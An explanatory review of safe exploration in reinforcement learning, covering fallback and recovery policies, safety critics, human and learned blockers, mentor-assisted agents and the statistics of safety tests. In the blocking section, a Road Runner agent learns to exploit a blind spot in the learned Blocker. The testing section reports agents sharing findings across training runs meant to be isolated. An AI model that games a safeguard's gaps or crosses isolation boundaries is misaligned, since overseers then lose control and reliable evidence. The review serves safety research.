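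Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated car should reach when it cannot continue driving. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after the power cut, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith renewed a call for a minimum standard for what counts as one. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of stopping on the hard shoulder. It requires the car to stay within its safety limits all the way there, which the Cruise robotaxi did not do.

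## What if the fallback policy, or the rule for using it, has to be learned?

Engineers designed most of the fallback policies described so far using a model of the machine. For a robot that works from camera images, there may be no such model, and nobody may be able to write down the states in which a fallback should take over. The agent can then learn the fallback, the switching rule or both from data. A learned fallback still has to recognise danger, take over in time, recover the system and be free to act, but its success also depends on what the data contained.

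### Why examples of danger are hard to avoid

Many methods train a neural network to estimate the risk of each action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, fit such a network, which they call a safety critic, to the equation

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where c is 1 if the state s violates the safety limit and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The discount factor γ_risk makes distant violations count for less, so it also determines how early the alarm can come. Suppose γ_risk is 0.8 and the fallback takes over when the estimate exceeds 0.3. If a crash is certain in five steps, the estimate is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, but one step earlier it is only 0.26. A robot that needs eight steps to stop would crash even with a perfect critic.

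As in batch learning, records without violations do not show such a critic where danger begins. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent without prior knowledge or a model of its environment avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. An agent with a good model might do better, just as chemists avoid certain chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) likewise says that zero failures is impossible if an agent learns only by acting and its only information about danger is a signal that it has failed.

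Examples of danger can come from four main sources.

| Source | What the agent learns from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Safe runs, or accidents that people stage on purpose | Safe runs do not show where danger begins, and staged accidents can do damage |
| Simulation | Any number of simulated crashes | The simulator may leave out real dangers |
| Old data | Accidents that have already happened | There may be few accidents, or conditions may have changed |
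| Human intervention | Actions that a person blocked just before they did harm | Someone has to watch for hours and react in time |

Thananjeyan's group staged accidents by starting the agent in different places and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. This is reasonable if the obstacle is plastic and the robot moves slowly, but researchers can't deliberately injure a pedestrian. People are also hard to simulate, yet Saunders and colleagues consider tasks involving people the most safety-critical.

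### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

An agent doesn't need accident data if it treats every unfamiliar state as risky. García and Fernández (2014) take this approach with their PI-SRL algorithm in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm starts from a safe but mediocre baseline policy and stores the states this policy visits, along with its actions. To explore, the agent adds random noise to the stored actions. If the nearest stored state is more than a distance θ from the current state, the baseline policy takes over until the agent is back in a familiar state. They set θ to the average distance between successive states in a run of the baseline policy.

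They tested the algorithm on a simulated car that had to park in a garage behind an obstacle. The baseline policy took the longer route around it. When the exploration noise had a standard deviation of 0.0009, the car had no collisions in 500 attempts but improved only slightly. At 0.09 it found a shorter route on the other side of the obstacle and earned the highest total reward, but it collided in 78.8 of 500 attempts on average, or about 16%. Even more noise led to more collisions and less reward.

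The rule measures distance, which is only a rough guide to danger. A wall can be closer than θ to a familiar state, and the baseline policy may be unable to recover from an unfamiliar one. The stored states also reflect the conditions in which the agent recorded them. When the researchers tripled the random error in the steering, the car collided repeatedly, even with exploration switched off. They accept that the agent cannot avoid every accident once it explores beyond the baseline policy.

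### Predicting violations

Recovery RL, developed by Thananjeyan's group, uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward and proposes an action at each step. If the safety critic's risk estimate for that action is above a threshold, a recovery policy trained to minimise this estimate chooses the action instead. The agent first trains the critic and the recovery policy on the staged violations, then keeps updating both as it acts.

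After the recovery policy steps in during training, the agent records the result as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. The task policy then learns that risky proposals lead to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy had no useful record of what its proposals led to, and it rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues measured success by the ratio of completed tasks to violations during live training. In six simulated tasks, this ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as with the next best method. On a real surgical research robot that had to avoid plastic obstacles, it was three times as high, over three runs per method. But a method can have a high ratio and still commit many violations. The researchers added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so a method with 999 successes and 99 violations scores 10, the same as one with 9 successes and no violations.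 The ratio also leaves out the staged violations.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but it did so too late or the recovery policy could not handle it. The researchers find this encouraging because the robot could call a human supervisor instead of switching to the recovery policy. That would help only if the state were still recoverable and the supervisor responded fast enough.

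Conservative Safety Critics, the method of Bharadhwaj's group, deliberately overestimates risk. It reverses the penalty used in CQL, the batch learning method that keeps value estimates low, so that estimates of the failure probability come out too high. There is no separate fallback policy. The agent draws up to 100 actions from its current policy in search of one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If it finds none, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

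$$\epsilon=(1-\gamma)\,(\chi-\hat p)$$

where χ is the permitted failure probability per episode and p̂ is the share of recent episodes that ended in failure. With χ at 3%, γ at 0.99 and recent failures at 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. If recent failures rise to 5%, it becomes negative. No probability can be below it, so the agent always takes the action that looks safest among the 100. That action may still be dangerous if all 100 are.

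Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each update, but this bound contains the same kind of error term that makes the bound for CPO too loose to be useful. Their bound also subtracts an amount that depends on how much the critic overestimates risk. This amount could offset the error term, but the agent cannot measure it without knowing the true risk.

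In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. There were still "quite a few failures" when the researchers set the permitted probability of failure to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training, when the agent knew least about its surroundings. The failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits.

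### Learning from a person who blocks actions

A person can supply examples of danger without letting the harm happen. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, where they defined certain events as catastrophic. A person watched a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours, blocked each catastrophic action and replaced it with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for proposing the catastrophic action. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

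| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The remaining deaths in Road Runner show how a learned safeguard can fail. The player could die at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, and score more points there than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, a position the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous, and the death rate rose to 20 per 10,000 frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels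 in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which brought the rate down to the figure in the table.

Random exploration sometimes led to deaths that the Blocker missed, and the extra points reinforced the actions that caused them, so the agent did not need to know that the Blocker existed. A test on random situations would underestimate the danger, because training can steer the agent towards the few situations where the safeguard fails.

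Removing the safeguard after training was not safe either. In another experiment, the person blocked catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards the agent only received large penalties for them, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action in a dangerous position varied between one in a billion and 30%.

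Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time needed to train the safeguard as the time per observation, times the number of observations per catastrophic example, times the number of examples. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days, so training a safeguard takes much more human time when the agent is already safer.

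The games were also easy for the overseer because, unlike with the gas turbine, a single late correction could always prevent the catastrophe.

More recent work tries to reduce the operator's workload. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most systems for training robots with human help, an operator still has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and work out the correction. It gives these tasks to a second learning agent, which also decides when to return control to the robot's policy. The person remains as a backstop and is most important early in training, because the agent and the policy learn at the same time and neither has had much practice yet.

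### Keeping a running total of cost

The methods so far judge each action by a fixed level of risk or by its distance from familiar states. SAILR, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), compares the action with what a backup policy would do, and the backup takes over if the action would raise the expected cost by more than a set amount. The safety guarantee covers both training and deployment, provided that the intervention rule meets certain conditions and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for a modified version of the task. But increases just under the threshold still add up, so 50 successive actions that each raise the expected cost by 0.1 would raise it by 5 in total.

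*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm developed at ETH Zurich that keeps a running total instead. SOOPER requires a conservative prior policy as its fallback. Developers can train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data, and it doesn't have to perform well as long as it is safe.

SOOPER also learns a model of the environment. In practice, this is a group of neural networks, and their disagreement σ serves as the measure of uncertainty, as in some batch learning methods. The agent uses the model to predict the cost of taking an action once and following the prior policy from then on, with a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

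$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c_k+\lambda\,\sigma_k\big)\Big]$$

At step t, the learner may act only if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t)<d$$

The first term is the cost already incurred and d is the budget. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 6, ignoring discounting. If the predicted cost is 3, the total is 9 and the learner may act. If the predicted cost is 5, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. The two predictions may have the same expected cost, 2.5, and differ only in the penalty added for uncertainty, which might be 0.5 in a familiar state and 2.5 in an unfamiliar one.

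Like the Simplex rule, the test checks one action ahead, so whenever the learner acts, the prior policy could still take over at the next step and finish within the budget on average. At the first step, nothing has been checked yet, so the prior policy has to be safe from the start.

### Training that ends when the fallback would take over

The learner practises inside the model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the real system would call the prior policy, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that state. If that estimate is 20 and the learner could earn 35 by a safe route of its own, training rewards it for finding that route instead of triggering the fallback.

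The complete algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode in the real environment, using the switching rule.
2. It updates the model with all the data collected so far.
3. It recalculates the predicted cost of the prior policy.
4. It trains the learner in the updated model, with a bonus for actions whose results are uncertain.

The bonus encourages the agent to collect data that reduce uncertainty. As the penalty shrinks, more actions pass the test. In two simulated tasks, the agent used the prior policy less as training went on. When the researchers left out the early endings, the costs remained high because the learner got no signal during training that its proposals would trigger the fallback.

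An earlier method, ActSafe, first explores without regard to reward to learn which policies are safe, then looks for a good one. According to Wendl and colleagues, it guarantees safety throughout and a nearly optimal policy at the end, but its performance during exploration may be arbitrarily poor. SOOPER explores and pursues reward at the same time. It also has a proven limit on the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy.

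### What the theorem promises

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every training episode. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment's random disturbances follow a normal distribution.
- The dynamics, reward and cost change smoothly, with known limits on their slopes and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are.
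- The model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics always lie within its stated confidence band.
- The prior policy meets the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start.

Even if all of this holds, a single episode can exceed the budget. In the example, suppose the proposed action incurs no cost itself and leads with equal probability to one of two states. From the first, the prior policy incurs no further cost, and from the second it incurs 6. The average is 3, so the action passes, but half of the episodes then end with a total cost of 6 and half with 12.

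Discounting weakens the guarantee further. If γ is 0.99, a crash with a cost of 1,000 at step 500 counts as only about 6.6, which fits within a budget of 10. On a car that receives 60 commands per second, step 500 comes after about eight seconds. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work limits on the probability of entering particular dangerous states.

### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment's, then let SOOPER continue learning in the test environment. The five tasks included a walking humanoid, a robot that moves between obstacles and a simulated race car. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout training on all five, and SOOPER earned at least about as much reward as any other method that met the limit. They ran each experiment five times. They usually averaged costs over 128 episodes,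 so the average could stay within the limit even if an occasional episode exceeded it.

SOOPER also stayed within the limit when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed its actions, which were on a scale from −1 to 1. These errors did not follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes. In a separate navigation task, SAILR, which used a hand-written policy that braked, also met the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. A prior policy that already does the task roughly right can guide exploration as well as interrupt it.

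The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car learned to earn about twice as much reward as the prior policy, while its average cost stayed within the limit. Results were similar when the researchers trained the prior policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving instead of in a simulator. The cost of a collision depended on the car's energy at impact, so the car could have touched a tyre and still stayed within the limit. Even if every run had stayed within the limit, five runs would be too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, that up to 45% of runs would exceed it.

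### Do neural networks meet the assumptions?

The theorem requires a known limit on the norm of the dynamics, the same kind of quantity that Fiedler and colleagues found users of SafeOpt could not determine in practice. The theorem also sets the uncertainty penalty λ by a formula:

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the model's confidence band, σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances, and C̄ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a constant of the model. If C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and σ_noise = 0.1, then λ = 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add about 6 to the predicted cost, more than half of a budget of 10, so the learner would hardly ever be allowed to act. In experiments on a task with a pole on a cart, larger penalties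 made the agent meet the limit more reliably, while smaller ones let it earn more reward.

The theorem also does not show that a group of neural networks is calibrated. As in batch learning, all the networks may make the same mistake, and the penalty is then close to zero where the agent needs it. Wendl and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable in their experiments, and suggest that developers can correct a model's confidence by comparing its predictions with data. But this comparison provides little information about states that the agent has not visited. The proof also does not account for errors in a second network, which learns the predicted cost Q.

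The theorem is therefore a good reason to design the switching rule this way, but the evidence that the neural-network version is safe comes from the experiments. The prior policy, like any fallback, may be unsafe in some states.

### Adding a learned backup to trusted ones

Another approach keeps trusted backup policies and uses learning only to extend them. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) builds on control barrier functions, which are positive in safe states and are used to rule out actions that would let them fall below zero. In the backup version, a state counts as safe if a model predicts that at least one backup policy could keep the system within its limits from there.

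Hand-designed backup policies are often cautious, so Rabiee and Safari's method, RLBUS, trains an additional one by reinforcement learning to enlarge the region of safe states. For example, if the existing backups can recover a pendulum from tilts of up to 10 degrees and the learned one can recover it from up to 15, the agent gains five degrees in which to explore. If the learned backup is poor, the existing ones should still protect the original region.

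Rabiee and Safari claim that the method guarantees no safety violations during training, which would be a much stronger guarantee than SOOPER's limit on average cost. They demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum, which has few state variables and well-understood physics. A robot that has to learn its dynamics from camera images would have to rely on a learned estimate of whether a backup will succeed.

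## How much must be known before exploration can be safe?

The guarantees described so far all depend on something known in advance, such as a limit on how steeply the score can change, a trusted fallback or, for SOOPER, a prior policy that is safe under every plausible version of the dynamics. They need this because, without prior knowledge or outside help, no agent can be sure of both surviving and learning to act well.

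### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent has a familiar action that earns 0.5 per step and another action that it has never tried. In the fatal world, the untried action destroys the agent, which earns nothing afterwards. In the rewarding world, it earns 1 per step from then on. The two worlds are otherwise identical. The argument has four steps:

1. Until the agent tries the new action, both worlds produce the same observations. Even a million steps with the familiar action give no information about the new one.
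2. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds up to that point. If it decides by tossing a coin, the odds are the same in both.
3. If it tries the new action, it destroys itself in the fatal world.
4. If it never tries the action, it earns only half of what it could in the rewarding world.

Waiting doesn't help. If an agent first tries the action after t of T steps, it earns 0.5(T − t) less than the best policy in the fatal world and 0.5t less in the rewarding one. The two losses always add up to 0.5T, so in at least one of the worlds the agent loses T/4 or more on average. It can avoid this loss only if it can tell the two worlds apart without trying the action.

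This agent can stay safe by keeping to the familiar action. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example where the agent has no such option. In one world, the first action earns 1 per step and the second leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In another world the two actions are swapped, so whichever one the agent takes first is a trap in one of the worlds.

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can undo every mistake. Others assume that it is reset after each episode. Still others compare the agent only with what it could achieve from its current state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that by this last standard, an agent in a permanent trap counts as a success, because every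 action is equally good there.

### An agent that has to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this lenient standard leads to disaster. Their agent cannot rule out any computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value V is a weighted average of its expected future rewards. An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment ν,

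$$V^*_\nu(h_t)-V^\pi_\nu(h_t)\;\to\;0\quad\text{with probability }1$$

Here h_t is the history before step t, and V* is the highest value still achievable given that history. The agent may make any number of mistakes, as long as it eventually does as well as its situation allows.

The theorem rests on one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven, which is that the agent's value never approaches 1, so nothing it does brings nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Roughly, an event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

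The proof uses the two-worlds argument repeatedly. Suppose an agent flying a helicopter has performed a certain dive nine times and never does it again. Some computable environment matches the real one until the tenth dive and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience fits both environments. In the imagined one, diving once more has a value of 1, while the agent's value stays clearly below 1, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. To be asymptotically optimal in *every* computable environment, it has to keep repeating the dive forever, along with every other course of action that it keeps having the chance to take. If each dive carries the same small risk of a crash, the helicopter will eventually crash.

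If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot reach any destructive state has usually lost most of its other abilities too. A chess program is an exception because it could never destroy itself. The theorem gives no timescale for either outcome. Nearly the same conclusion holds under the weaker requirement that the agent be optimal on average over time.

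But the theorem does not cover agents that aim for less than eventual optimality in every computable environment. A Bayesian agent, which weights each possible environment by its probability, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, with a 50% chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Trying again then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops, even though it may miss a large reward.

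### A safe policy with room to spare

The most common kind of prior knowledge is a policy that already meets the safety limit. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) also requires this baseline policy's expected cost per episode, d_b, to be strictly below the budget, d, and the agent must know d_b.

The further the baseline policy's expected cost is below the budget, the more the agent can safely explore. Suppose an episode has six steps, each costing at most 1, and the budget is 3. If the baseline's expected cost is 0.6 per episode, the agent could run an unknown policy in 44% of episodes, chosen at random, and still have an expected cost below 3 in the worst case. If the baseline's expected cost is 2.7, the agent could do so in only 9% of episodes.

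Bura and colleagues' algorithm uses the margin more carefully:

1. The agent runs only the baseline for the first K₀ episodes and estimates costs, rewards and transition probabilities from the results.
2. It then raises the estimated cost of each action according to how uncertain the estimates are, and considers only policies whose raised cost is within the budget.
3. Among these policies, it favours those that visit uncertain states and actions. It also assumes the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, which keeps the raised costs from stopping exploration altogether.

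With high probability, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost within the budget. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of episodes spent on the baseline alone is

$$K_0\approx\frac{S^2AH^4}{(d-d_b)^2}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps per episode. Halving the margin makes this initial period four times as long. In a small test problem with three states, two actions and six steps, the formula gives about 4,000 episodes for a baseline cost of 0.6 and about 259,000 for 2.7.

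This doesn't contradict the two-worlds argument, because the agent starts over after every episode and the budget allows some harm. If the budget were zero, no baseline could have a margin below it, so the method could not start.

### Practising where a fall does no harm

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) uses Philippe Petit's 1974 tightrope walk between two towers to illustrate another kind of knowledge, which is knowing which situations are similar. A walker can safely practise a step that can be fatal at that height on a similar rope a few feet off the ground.

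Their agent receives a list of such analogies, which gives the corresponding outcomes for any two state-action pairs and a limit on how much their probabilities can differ. If a step to the left moves the walker the same way on both ropes, the difference is zero, and every practice step is evidence about the high rope. SafeOpt's slope limit is a similar assumption.

The agent must also know a set of safe states and actions to start from, and which actions do immediate harm. It must learn which harmless-looking actions lead to a state where every action is harmful, such as a loss of balance. It adds an action to the safe set only once it has established a safe way back, and it concentrates on actions that might lead to the goal.

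Chance outcomes make this harder, because a rope that has held 100 times may still break. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a minimum probability τ for any outcome that can happen. If τ is 1%, the agent can conclude with 99% confidence that an outcome is impossible after 459 independent attempts in which it has not occurred. If τ is 0.1%, this takes about 4,600 attempts. Without a known minimum, no number of attempts would be enough to rule an outcome out.

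Under these and some further assumptions, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the agent never takes a harmful action, however long it runs. It also acts nearly as well as the best safe policy in all but a limited number of steps. This second result requires that whenever the agent needs to add another action, the states it can already visit safely include close analogies for the way back from that action.

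In tests on two small simulated problems, a grid of islands and a platform game, the method never reached an unsafe state. Three methods without safety restrictions used the same analogies but reached, on average, between 85 and 5,016 unsafe states in the grid and between 83 and 768 in the game. But a false analogy would void the guarantee. If the wind is stronger at a thousand feet than near the ground, practice on the low rope makes the high one look safer than it is.

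### Keeping a way home

An agent may know neither a safe policy for the whole task nor a safe place to practise, but still have an idea of which moves it could undo. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety in these terms. Suppose someone may recall the agent at a random time T. An exploration policy is safe at level p if there is a return policy π_r such that

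$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[P(\text{the agent gets home from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big]\;\ge\;p$$

where s_T is the agent's state when the recall comes and β is its belief, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the environment. A novice helicopter pilot follows a similar rule by staying low enough to land safely if the motor stops.

The return policy has to work even though the agent doesn't know which version of the environment is real. Suppose a valley has only one way out, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the agent can't turn back if it chooses wrong. A way home certainly exists, but the agent has only a 50% chance of taking it.

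The agent also cannot simply plan with average probabilities. Suppose a rover must climb a slope to get out, and there is a 50% chance that the slope is always climbable and a 50% chance that it never is. Under the average model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. The rover's actual chance of getting out is 50%, however often it tries.

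Safe policies are also hard to compute. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. They therefore use a stricter condition that can be checked quickly. It uses the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the agent is uncertain about the result of a move. Every policy that meets this condition is safe under the agent's belief, but some safe policies fail it. In one of their grid experiments, the method overestimated the chance of getting stranded by a factor of two.

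*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtains a similar guarantee with less computation by extending safe Bayesian optimisation to agents that move between states. It assumes that each action always has the same result in a given state.

Both approaches require correct beliefs. If a rover's model wrongly predicts that it can climb wet sand, the rover will classify a sandy crater as safe. The condition in the 2012 paper also covers only whether the agent can return. A household robot could break a vase and still meet this condition if it can get back to its charger, so damage needs a separate limit.

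### Asking someone who knows

Much of what people know about danger is hard to write down as a set of analogies or probabilities. An agent could instead ask a person when it needs that knowledge. In the two-worlds example, an adviser who knows which world the agent is in can answer by naming one action, so the agent doesn't have to risk anything to find out.

Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an adviser, who then acts in its place. The adviser must never enter a trap and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability, but may otherwise act poorly. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the adviser, one of which is true. It regularly picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action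 under every hypothesis that is still plausible, which would make the action safe, and delegates if not.

The proof limits both the total reward lost and the number of delegations. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times as long, the limit on loss grows about eightfold and the limit on delegations about doubles. But the limits also grow quickly with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, the limit on loss rules nothing out until the horizon exceeds a million steps, and with 100 the horizon must exceed a trillion, even ignoring a constant that the paper leaves unspecified.

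Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that works in any computable environment. It explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. It needs the mentor less over time and eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. In a simulated grid where about a fifth of the squares were traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Only its exploration is safe, because when it acts on its own it may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and destroy itself.

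### How much help is enough?

Asking for help does not work in every environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures safety by the probability of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding it at each step.

In some environments, an agent that asks a mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and sets the correct action for each region independently. The agent never asks for help in most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and these risks add up to near certainty.

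The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern and advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm learns to predict what the mentor would do and sometimes checks its predictions by asking. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor, when asked for help, chose the action it now intends to take. The checks keep its mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how bad each mistake can be. As the planned run gets longer, the agent's total added risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks.

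The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward in an environment with traps and no resets. If n numbers describe the state, the proven limit on the number of questions in T steps grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

The table illustrates this with all other factors in the limit set to 1. A drone's state takes 12 numbers, three each for position, velocity, tilt and rotation.

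| Numbers that describe the state | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 12 | 59% | 10⁵² steps |

At a hundred commands per second, a million steps last less than three hours, and the pilot of this drone would have to answer about 59 questions every second. The formula gives an upper limit for the worst case, so a real agent may need far less help. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. Their proof also assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody knows how to do in general.

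These proofs assume that the mentor always answers before the agent has to act, but a human supervisor may not respond in time. For example, the operator of the Uber test car was looking down when help was needed.

### What caution costs

An agent that relies on a baseline, on analogies or on a mentor makes fewer risky trials and so usually learns more slowly. Conservative exploration, for example, requires that at every point in training the agent has earned at least a set share, such as 90%, of what the baseline policy would have earned by then. If the baseline earns 1 per episode and a trial of something new may earn nothing, the agent can try something new in one of every ten episodes. A hundred trials then take 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 if the required share is 99%.

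This rule suits a chemical plant where a bad trial wastes a day's output, but it cannot make a fatal trial acceptable. A destroyed agent earns no more reward, while the total it is measured against keeps growing. However much reward the agent has accumulated, it will eventually fall below the required share of that total.

In Bura and colleagues' simulated video-streaming problem, which has 21 states and two actions, the formula for K₀ gives about 550,000 episodes on the baseline alone before the agent can explore, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm without safe exploration learned fastest but repeatedly broke the limit on using an expensive fast connection. An earlier safe algorithm, OptPess-LP, raised its cost estimates so much that it kept returning to the baseline for long periods.

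A very cautious baseline leaves more margin for exploration, but it may earn little while the agent is still using it. In the experiments, less cautious baselines led to modestly smaller total losses, probably because they earned more during the long initial period. However, the theoretical limit on the loss grows as the margin shrinks.

Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much caution limited exploration by a simulated rover that explored two square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that was hard to leave. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

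| Required probability of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Accepting a 30% risk of getting stranded instead of 2% let the rover learn almost five times as much. But the rover with no required probability of return learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a required probability of 98% did just as badly when it used average probabilities without the penalty for uncertainty.

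## Does a fall in harm during tests show that exploration is safe?

Most of the methods described so far have no proof that covers the experiments in which they did well. The case for them is that they caused fewer violations than the alternatives. This shows that an agent can explore safely in real use only if four premises hold:

1. Violations really fell in the tests.
2. The tests resemble real use.
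3. The recorded cost captures the harm that matters.
4. The method's assumptions hold outside the tests.

Even then, the remaining harm may be too great. A method that prevents 99% of 10,000 crashes still leaves 100.

### What a clean record shows

The best result a test can have is no violations at all. If a policy fails with probability p in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

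$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, which still allows 100 failures in 100,000 episodes. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 3 million episodes without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

These figures assume that the testers notice every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 episodes without a recorded failure give an upper limit of 0.2% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%. The figures also assume that the episodes are independent. Three thousand flights on one calm day, for example, provide no evidence about flying in wind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training runs that should have been isolated from one another shared what they had found, so those runs were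 not independent trials.

A learning agent violates this assumption in any case, because what it learns in one episode changes its policy in later ones. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 episodes without a failure but updates its policy every 30 episodes. The record still limits the *average* failure rate of the 100 policies it has tried to about 0.1%. But the current policy has run for only 30 episodes, so its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5%, and the next policy hasn't run at all. Earlier episodes are evidence about the next policy only if something limits how much one update can change the failure rate.

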